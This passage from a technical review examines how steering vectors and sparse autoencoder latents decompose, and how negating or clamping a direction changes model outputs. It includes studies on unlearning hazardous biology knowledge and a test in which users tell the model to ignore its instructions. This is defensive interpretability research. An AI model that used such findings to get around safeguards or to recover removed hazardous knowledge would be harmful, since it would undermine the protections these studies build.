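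The immediate reason is that steering vectors are far shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, so $w_i \cdot v$ is small compared with the bias $b_i$. Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't fix this. On ordinary text, the model's activations have a large negative component along the encoder direction of latent 4888, and the latent's bias of 89 offsets it, keeping the pre-activation near zero. Both prompts in a pair contain this component, so subtraction removes it and leaves the steering vector with about +6 along that direction. Making the vector ten times longer would give a pre-activation of about 60 + 89 = 149, even further from its usual value near zero.

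Adding the model's average activation to the vector before encoding it would restore the missing component. But a latent that is off at the average could still only increase from zero, so the encoding still couldn't represent negative coefficients.

SAEs that centre their inputs have the same problem in a different form. The SAE for a vision model in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) first subtracts a bias that is initialised to the average activation. That average has already cancelled out of a contrastive steering vector, so encoding the vector would subtract the average a second time.

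### Negative coefficients that become zero

Even an encoder with no bias would return zero for a latent with a negative coefficient. To estimate how common such latents are, Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately. Of the latents that were active on either set, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest average differences had negative differences.

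A non-negative SAE therefore misses about half of the latents that distinguish the two sets of prompts. It is less clear how much the missing half contributes to steering. About half of the differences would be negative even if they were pure noise, and Mayne and colleagues didn't test how well the vector steers without its negative terms.

An SAE can also represent a negative coefficient as a positive one on a different latent, which is worse than missing it. Latent 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so its true coefficient is negative, but the SAE gives it 0. Latent 3517 is rarely active on either set. But the two latents' directions have a cosine of −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 points towards 3517, and the SAE gives 3517 a positive coefficient.

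To see how large this effect can be, suppose the vector is exactly $-10\,d_{14004}$, all directions have length one, the encoder and decoder directions are the same, and there are no biases. The pre-activations are then

$$d_{14004}\cdot v = -10, \qquad d_{3517}\cdot v = -10 \times (-0.82) = 8.2 .$$

The SAE outputs $8.2\,d_{3517}$, which recovers $0.82^2$, or about 67%, of the vector's squared length. Someone who checked only the reconstruction error would think the decomposition was fairly good. They would then look up what 3517 responds to and conclude that the steering vector adds it, even though the model hardly uses 3517 on these prompts.

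### Two readings of one vector

For the prompts that produced the vector, "less of 14004" seems to be the correct description and "more of 3517" the wrong one. On other text, which description is correct depends on the activation before steering.

A sparse autoencoder might have two latents with exactly opposite directions, $P$ and $N$, where $P$ is active above zero on their shared axis and $N$ is active below zero. Suppose a steering vector moves the activation up by 4 along this axis.

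| Starting position | Activation of $N$ | Activation of $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 → 2 | stays at 0 |
| −1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| +1 | stays at 0 | 1 → 5 |

Added to an activation at −6, the vector only weakens $N$, at +1 it only strengthens $P$, and at −1 it does both. The vector is the same in each case, so examining it alone can't show which description applies. Mayne and colleagues therefore doubt that a steering vector has a "global" interpretation, one that holds whatever activation it is added to. They suggest that its effect on behaviour could differ between such cases, but did not test this.

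A signed latent would represent all three rows as +4, but later layers may still respond differently to losing $N$ than to gaining $P$.

Other algorithms can find coefficients without the SAE's encoder. Gradient pursuit, for example, searches for a few decoder directions that add up to the vector, so the encoder bias doesn't affect the result. Mayne and colleagues consider negative coefficients the more fundamental problem because these algorithms must still choose between subtracting one latent and adding another that points the opposite way.

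### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose fixing this by encoding each prompt's activation and then subtracting the codes, rather than subtracting the activations and encoding the result. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, so its biases work as intended. The differences between codes can be negative, and the coefficients for latents 14004 and 3517 reflect how their activations differ between the prompts.

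The cost is that the SAE now makes two errors per pair instead of one. If $e_n^+$ and $e_n^-$ are the parts of the two activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the codes leave out

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(e_n^+ - e_n^-\right).$$

This could matter a lot because steering vectors are short. Suppose the vector has length 10 and each error has length 20. If the two errors are unrelated, their difference is about 28 long, nearly three times the length of the vector. Averaging over 290 pairs would reduce the random part to about 1.7, and anything the SAE misses equally in both prompts cancels. But an error that occurs on most positive prompts and few negative ones would remain, and it could well be part of the behaviour.

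Mayne and colleagues left testing this repair to future work. A blog post, *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, offers a little evidence that the order of the steps can matter little in easy cases. For a refusal direction in the model Phi-3 Mini, gradient pursuit and subtracting average codes picked out the same two latents. For sycophancy in Google's Gemma models, the experimenters found no sparse combination of latents that reproduced the effects of steering.

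### Feature Guided Activation Additions

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, built steering vectors from differences between codes. Their method has four steps:

- Encode the desired and undesired examples, average each set, and subtract.
- Discard latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and those that respond most to the marker at the start of a text.
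- Keep the $n_1$ largest positive differences and the $n_2$ largest negative ones as a target.
- Use a linear model of how steering vectors change SAE latents to find a vector that should produce the target.

They tested it with nine goals, such as anger, praise and weddings, at layer 12 of two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each continuation of "I think" from 0 to 1 for the desired behaviour and for coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings.

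| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference of activations | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Decoder direction of one latent | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Linear model, one latent as target | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The new method scored best on eight of the nine goals in the smaller model, but on only four in the larger one. Negative coefficients can't explain its lead over the mean difference, because Soo and colleagues set $n_2$ to 0 in these tests. In preliminary trials, negative latents had often made steering worse.

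They attribute this to an asymmetry in meaning. For praise, many of the positive latents concern encouragement, admiration or good wishes, while the negative ones cover criticism, misbehaviour, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Because there are many more ways not to praise someone than to praise them, suppressing all the negative latents could remove a lot that the model needs for ordinary sentences.

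This evidence comes from small trials, with two goals and ten continuations for each combination of $n_1$ and $n_2$. Some latents on the positive side also have no obvious connection to praise. The largest concerns sentence starters, and the fifth largest concerns mathematical notation.

A simpler explanation is that the negative latents reflect whatever the undesired examples were about. For the conspiracy goal, these examples included a debunked claim, a rainy forecast, a phone battery and a film with good reviews. The strongest negative latents included one for evidence-based research, a reasonable opposite of a conspiracy theory, but also one for weather. For the love goal, the undesired examples expressed hatred and indifference, and the strongest negative latents included indifference and disdain. Soo and colleagues found that negative latents depended heavily on the choice of undesired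 examples.

Another reason to expect little from negative targets is that a non-negative latent can't go below zero. A latent for weather is probably already at zero when the model continues "I think", so a vector meant to lower it may only disturb other things. Negative terms should be more useful when the unwanted latent is already active, which these open-ended prompts rarely ensured.

### Later methods and the negative side

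Several other methods also compare two encoded sets of prompts and keep only the latents that increase from one set to the other. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, lists the most active latents at the end of prompts with and without an instruction, then removes from the first list any that also appear in the second. For an instruction to write in lower case, this left latents 5821 and 16364. Latents 6919 and 15917 were among the top five only without the instruction, so they are left out of the result.

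Steering with each of the two selected latents separately produced lower-case text in 91% and 92% of cases, compared with 96% for the mean difference. For JSON, a structured data format, the best latent reached only 44%, while the mean difference reached 98%. A single latent clearly doesn't supply everything in the mean difference, but the missing part could be other positive latents as easily as negative ones. The labels were also a poor guide, since neither lower-case latent had a label related to lower case.

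SAEs can also be used to clean up a mean difference instead of replacing it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, starting with vectors from only 50 pairs of examples. A language model read the labels of all latents with positive differences and judged 93.6% of them irrelevant to the behaviour. The researchers subtracted a weighted average of the irrelevant directions and added relevant ones that the examples had missed. For corrigibility, the share of answers showing the behaviour was 88% without steering, 86% with the original vector and 98% with the refined one. Each share is based on 50 questions, and the researchers tuned the method's settings for each behaviour. The language model never examined latents with negative differences, so the refined vector still contains anything those latents contributed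 to the original.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplify the latents that best separate positive from negative examples, and report success rates 4% to 16% higher. Their method should be able to preserve negative coefficients, because a latent can separate the two sets by being more active on the negative examples. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) handles suppression by treating the unwanted behaviour as the positive set. It builds a direction from the latents that increase most, then subtracts the whole direction.

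Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a new SAE on differences between activations. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch, subtract, and fit an SAE with just 16 latents, no data centring and no decoder bias. Training on differences removes the mismatch that made the encoder bias dominate in Gemma. The latents are still non-negative, but the decoder can learn a direction such as $-d_{14004}$ and add it.

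To label the latents, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with each direction and had a language model describe how the output changed. They also measured how similar these changes were across 128 instructions. In seven of eight settings, the directions that survived their filtering had more consistent effects on average than the mean difference. For medical text at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity was 0.46, compared with 0.18 for the mean difference. Filtering accounts for part of the improvement. These labels describe the effect of adding a direction, so they avoid the mistake of naming latent 3517 from the text that activates it. But they don't show whether the effect comes from adding one feature or removing another.

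These problems don't arise when steering by setting a single latent to a positive value, because there is no difference vector to decompose. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled text to choose the latents in Gemma 2 and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though prompting still worked better.

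## Steering with a negated direction

To reduce a behaviour, researchers can subtract its steering vector, remove the model's activity along that direction, or set an SAE latent to a negative value. People call all three "suppressing" a concept, but they change the activations in different ways.

### Three operations on one direction

Suppose a unit vector $d$ represents a concept. On ordinary text, the activation vector $x$ has a component along $d$ between −1 and 10, and near 0 if the text is unrelated to the concept. An SAE has a latent for the concept, with activation $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot x)$ and decoder direction $d$.

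- Projecting the direction out replaces $x$ with $x - (d \cdot x)\,d$, so the component becomes 0.
- Subtracting a fixed multiple, such as 4, replaces $x$ with $x - 4d$.
- Clamping the latent to a negative value, such as −20, replaces $x$ with $x + (-20 - a)\,d$ wherever the latent is active, and changes nothing elsewhere.

| Component before | Projected out | 4 subtracted | Latent clamped to −20 |
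|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | −20 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

Projection keeps the component inside its usual range. Subtraction does so only in the top row, because it always removes 4, even when the component is smaller than that. The clamp moves the component outside the range every time it acts, but it acts only on text where the latent is active. It therefore makes a larger change than subtraction but affects only a few tokens, while subtraction affects all of them.

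These results depend on the assumed range. If the component were about 5 on nearly all text, projecting it out would move almost every activation outside its usual range. A signed latent that works as a control in both directions already takes negative values, so clamping it to −2 could keep it within its usual range.

### Clamping latents to remove biology knowledge

The best-known use of negative clamping is in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, where Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as bioterrorism and enhanced viruses. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

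Farrell and colleagues first studied latent 9163 in layer 9 of Gemma 2B, which is active on text about natural selection and adaptation. One question was what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct answer, A, is that human activity creates selective pressure for resistant bacteria. They clamped the latent wherever it was active in the question.

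| Latent clamped to | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with over 99% probability |
| −5 | A, almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A loses probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with over 99% probability |

Zeroing the latent therefore had no effect, but clamping it to a large negative value changed the answer. The latent's highest activation on the biology questions was 10.88, so −20 is almost twice as far from zero, in the opposite direction. The side effects were small. The model predicted web text almost as well as before, and its score on unrelated questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

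Farrell and colleagues then moved to Gemma 2 2B and clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once, choosing ones that were often active on hazardous biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model's weights so that its activations on hazardous text become abnormal. Clamping removed about as many correct answers as RMU did. It lowered accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions but did less damage to the prediction of web text. They concluded that SAEs would have to improve before they could compete with fine-tuning, and that negative values are necessary. They base the second conclusion on the experiment with latent 9163, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

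### Why −20 worked and 0 did not

One explanation for the failure of zeroing is that several latents carry the knowledge needed for the bat question, so the model can do without any one of them. If so, zeroing should start to work when it covers enough latents.

A later study gives this some support. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on profiles of invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time. They picked the 50 to 500 latents most specific to that author and multiplied each by

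$$w_i = e^{-4 c_i},$$

where $c_i$ runs from 0 for the least specific of the chosen latents to 1 for the most specific. The most specific latent therefore keeps 1.8% of its activation, and none becomes negative. In most settings, the model's loss rose two to six times as much on the forgotten author as on the others. For Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio went from 3.1 with 4,000 latents in the SAE to 6.1 with 64,000. GPT-2 small got no benefit from a larger SAE.

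So negative values aren't always necessary for selective damage. But a ratio doesn't measure how much the model forgot, since increases of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ratio as increases of 2 and 1. Hatua and colleagues also compare against the original model without an SAE, so the increases probably include some damage from imperfect reconstruction.

Redundancy explains why clamping latent 9163 to 0 failed. It could also explain why clamping it to −20 succeeded, if the other latents partly share its direction $d$. Suppose four of them are active at 8, each with a cosine of 0.5 to $d$. Together they contribute $4 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 16$ along $d$, and clamping latent 9163 to −18 brings the total to −2. The clamp would then mostly cancel their contribution, leaving the component along $d$ near its normal range.

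A less favorable explanation is that the latent's encoder only detects biology, and clamping the latent then adds a large vector that disrupts the model's computation regardless of the vector's direction. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping each latent's encoder and replacing its decoder direction with that of a random latent. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less biology knowledge and raised the loss on web text more, so the original directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well.

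The bat question comes from Gemma 2B, and the details fit disruption. The clamp made the model wrong in 19 of the 24 orderings, which leaves five correct. A model that ignored the question and always chose the same letter would get six. The small side effects don't count against disruption either, because they depend on how rarely the detector goes off on other text. (RMU may work in a similar way. Farrell and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and Chughtai that removing a single direction from an RMU-treated model restores much of the lost knowledge.)

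The negative side of the latent could also mean something like the opposite of natural selection. The bat question is a small test of this. Option D comes closest to reversing the correct answer, because it denies that living conditions influence resistance at all. The model instead switched to C, which makes the unrelated claim that captive bats catch more infections. One question is weak evidence, but none of these experiments gives any positive reason to believe in an opposite meaning. Disruption seems the best explanation for Gemma 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, where the direction mattered, cancelling related latents is at least as plausible as disruption.

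### Choosing when to clamp

The method improved a great deal in 2025, and the improvement came from better detection. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, kept the large negative clamp but made it depend on the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, has three steps:

- Choose about 20 latents with much higher average squared activations on hazardous text than on ordinary text.
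- For each new input, find the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents is active.
- If that share is higher than for 95% of ordinary passages, clamp all the chosen latents at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

The clamp therefore applies even to tokens on which a latent was inactive, unlike in the 2024 method. The table gives scores on questions that Gemma 2 2B always answered correctly before the intervention. For each method, it uses the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% of the score on unrelated questions.

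| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping of Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the new method removes nearly all of the advantage the model got from its knowledge. When Muhamed and colleagues used the same latents without the check on the whole input, clamps stronger than −100 also lowered the score on unrelated questions. Better selection of latents also helped, but less, lowering the biology score by 8% on average at the same clamp strength.

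The exact negative value hardly mattered. A clamp of −25 came close to the best result, and values from −100 to −500 did about equally well with 10 to 20 latents. We would expect this if the clamp breaks the model's ability to answer, because a more negative value would then have little left to break. A guardrail that detects hazardous questions and then breaks the answer may be useful, but it isn't evidence about what a negative activation means.

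### Subtracting a steering vector

Subtracting a steering vector is less drastic and reduces how much a model writes about a concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", in Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They subtracted the vectors while the model answered prompts written to bring up the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on absence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

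Telling the model to avoid the concept worked better than subtracting the vector in every setting, with scores of 1.26 to 1.45 for the instruction and 0.83 to 1.21 for the negated vectors. Subtracting the vector worked better in the larger models when users told the model to ignore its instructions, which doesn't stop the subtraction. In that test, which used 20 concepts based on simple rules, the negated vector scored 0.73 in the 27-billion-parameter model and the best instruction scored 0.28.

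The training method is interesting because it treats the two signs differently. When Wu and colleagues train a vector $w$ to promote a concept, they add a positive multiple of it. When they train it to suppress the concept, they use

$$x' = x - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

This is projection with a ReLU added. A positive component along $w$ becomes 0, and a negative one is unchanged. In the table of operations, this would turn 8, 2, 0 and −1 into 0, 0, 0 and −1, so no value leaves its usual range. At test time, however, the paper goes back to subtracting fixed multiples of $w$, so its suppression scores don't show whether this gentler operation would have done better.

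The scores also can't distinguish less of a concept from its opposite, because the rating only measures whether the concept is absent. Gangloff (2026) measured the text more directly in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, a study of mathematical concepts. While a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model continued texts about one concept, Gangloff steered it with the vector of a more general concept that includes the first. The steering strength is a multiple of the typical length of an activation vector.

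| Steering strength | Uses of the general concept's name per 100 words |
|---|---|
| +0.55 | 0.73 |
| +0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.51 |
| −0.36 | 0.43 |
| −0.55 | 0.33 |

Subtracting a concept's direction made the concept's name appear less often, which is "less of X" in the literal sense. This took a strength of at least 0.24, and above 0.55 the text became incoherent. A judge model also detected the removal, but only slightly more than it detected the effect of random directions (−0.18 against −0.11). On prompts unrelated to the concepts, the names were almost absent with or without steering, so subtraction had almost nothing to remove.

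Gangloff also offers a reason for such weak effects. The direction that best indicates that a text is about a mathematical concept is nearly perpendicular to the direction that makes the model write the concept's name. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them ranged from −0.06 to +0.11. A vector can therefore detect a concept well but work poorly when subtracted, since most of what it changes in the output has little to do with the concept's name.

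### Steering towards English and away from it

Even along an axis with two clear ends, the two signs need not work equally well. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this with the language in which a model answers, which is easy to measure. For each pair of languages, Srivastav collected activations on at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs, computed their principal components, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. Steering then adds

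$$h' = h + \alpha\, \Delta\, d,$$

where $d$ is the chosen direction, $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the average Chinese activation moves to the average English position along the axis. Steering from English to Chinese uses the same axis with the opposite sign.

Srivastav tried steering at many layers and strengths, and counted an output as a success if at least 80% of it was in the target language and it was not too repetitive.

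| Model and languages | Success away from English | Success towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, Chinese | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 1B, Chinese | 15% | 46% |
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 14% | 37% |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 21% | 35% |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 11% | 46% |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 23% | 45% |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 20% | 36% |

Steering towards English worked over a wider range in all eight settings. These percentages describe the range of settings that work, not the best result. Each of the four larger models in the table could switch completely in both directions at some layer and strength. Random directions of the same length had very little effect. In one test on Qwen 2B, steering towards Chinese made 99% of the characters Chinese, while a random direction made 3% Chinese.

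The measurement may explain part of the asymmetry in the Chinese settings. The score is the share of Chinese characters, so any text without them counts as successful steering towards English, even if it isn't good English. But the Spanish settings used a language classifier and showed the same pattern, which this flaw can't explain. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish, so the asymmetry seems specific to English.

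Projecting out the axis suggests why. In Qwen 2B, answers to Chinese prompts were normally 89% Chinese characters. Srivastav removed the difference between Chinese and English along the axis by setting the component to its average over both languages, roughly the midpoint. This changed little in the early and middle layers, but at the last layer the share fell to 18% and the answers were mostly English.

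An off-centre threshold would produce both results. If English is at −1, Chinese is at +1, and the model writes Chinese only above +0.4, then Chinese text has to move by 0.6 to switch, English text has to move by 1.4, and a component of 0 gives English. The threshold can't fully explain the results, because the range of steering strengths that work also depends on how soon stronger steering ruins the text. Strong steering in late layers ruined it in every model that Srivastav tested in full. But the example illustrates how a direction can have opposite effects even if the midpoint isn't neutral.

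### Benchmark scores under reversed vectors

Steering can also affect abilities not obviously related to the concept. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. None of the methods that change activations expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. But weak steering sometimes slightly raised scores on unrelated benchmarks.

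The steering vectors were reversed to test whether any small disturbance would improve the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some of the gains disappeared, and others became losses. If disturbing the model were enough to produce the gains, the reversed vectors should have helped too.

As with signed latents, we can split the effect of steering into a part $L$ that reverses when we negate the direction and a part $Q$ that doesn't. If the original direction gives a gain of 1 point and its negation gives a loss of 1 point, then $L = 1$ and $Q = 0$. If the negation has no effect instead, then $L = Q = 0.5$, so half of the original gain doesn't depend on the sign.

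Yang and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that the concept interacts with the ability being tested. They may be right, but the result is only weak evidence for this, although it is good evidence that the sign of a weak vector matters. An irrelevant direction could also produce a small asymmetry. A weak vector that happens to correct a few borderline answers will make others wrong, and reversing it changes which answers are corrected and which become wrong. Whichever sign scores higher on a particular set of questions will look beneficial.

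### Tokens that happen to point the other way

The clearest account of how subtraction can produce something unrelated comes from a model whose concepts are part of its design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens. Just before the output, the model represents each position as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder. The step from there to the tokens' scores, or logits, is linear, so each concept makes a separate contribution to every token's logit. For a concept with direction $e_c$ and a token $v$ with output vector $W_v$, the alignment is

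$$a_v = W_v \cdot e_c .$$

The obvious way to suppress a concept is to subtract its contribution at some strength $s$, which replaces the logit $\ell_v$ of each token $v$ with $\ell_v - s\,a_v$, where $a_v$ is the concept's contribution to that logit. This lowers the logits of tokens that the concept promotes, but it also raises the logits of tokens for which $a_v$ is negative. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the tokens that rose included "problem" and "breakpoints".

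The output vector for "breakpoint" happens to point partly away from the publishing direction, although a breakpoint is not the opposite of a publisher. A vocabulary contains far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so many unrelated tokens will have negative alignments with any concept, and a few of those alignments will be large.

Madsen and colleagues prevent this with a ReLU:

$$\ell_v \;\to\; \ell_v - s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_v).$$

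The logits of tokens with positive alignment fall by the same amount as before, and the rest stay at their original values. The example below uses four tokens and invented numbers, and assumes the publishing concept is present at strength 1, so $s = 1$ removes its contribution exactly and $s = 2$ reverses it. Each cell gives the logit and the resulting probability.

| Token | Alignment | Original | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 2$ with ReLU |
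|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | +3 | 4 (56%) | 1 (5%) | −2 (0.1%) | −2 (0.5%) |
| "editor" | +1 | 3 (21%) | 2 (15%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (11%) |
| "river" | 0 | 3 (21%) | 3 (40%) | 3 (12%) | 3 (78%) |
| "breakpoints" | −2 | 1 (3%) | 3 (40%) | 5 (87%) | 1 (11%) |

At $s = 1$, "breakpoints" rises from 3% to 40%. This is reasonable, because the publishing concept had been lowering its logit, which would be 3 without the concept. At $s = 2$, "breakpoints" becomes the most likely word, and its logit rises above 3. With the ReLU, "breakpoints" still gains some probability, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, but "river" stays about 7.4 times as likely, as it was originally.

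The ReLU version depends on which alignments count as negative. The model's predictions don't determine this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If we lower all four alignments by 1, to +2, 0, −1 and −3, plain subtraction gives the same probabilities as before. The ReLU version doesn't, because "editor" is now at zero and keeps its full logit. One sensible convention would be to measure alignments from their average over the vocabulary.

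The fix is also only partial in Steerling-8B itself, because Madsen and colleagues combine it with a second step that subtracts a multiple of the concept's direction from the activations in earlier layers. That step has no ReLU, so it can still promote tokens that point in the opposite direction.

The ReLU in Steerling-8B acts on the tokens, and prevents the subtraction from promoting words that the concept had merely disfavoured. Wu and colleagues used a ReLU on the activation in training, so that the method doesn't subtract a concept that isn't there. A method could use both ReLUs.

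### What "minus X" gives

Subtracting a concept reduces it when the concept is present and the subtraction is no larger than the amount present. The mathematical texts and the $s = 1$ column for the four tokens are examples. Projection automatically subtracts exactly the amount present if text without the concept has a value of zero. In the language experiment, that value wasn't zero, and projection produced English.

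Beyond that point, the result depends on what the model uses the other side of the direction for. That side can represent an opposite if the researcher built the direction from two alternatives and the model can produce both, but the opposite is only the alternative the researcher chose. For example, subtracting the English direction gives Chinese if the direction was built from English and Chinese, and Spanish if it was built from English and Spanish.

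If a concept has no opposite, as is probably the case for publishing and natural selection, subtracting more of its direction pushes the model toward whatever happens to lie the other way, such as "breakpoints", or leaves it unable to answer at all.

Researchers can often predict whether subtracting a direction will make a model write about a particular subject or disrupt its output. They can calculate the value an activation would have along the direction after the subtraction, then look for ordinary text with similar values. If they find plenty of such text and it shares a subject, that subject is a reasonable guess at what the steered model will write about. If they find none, as would presumably happen at −20 for latent 9163, the safest prediction is disrupted output.
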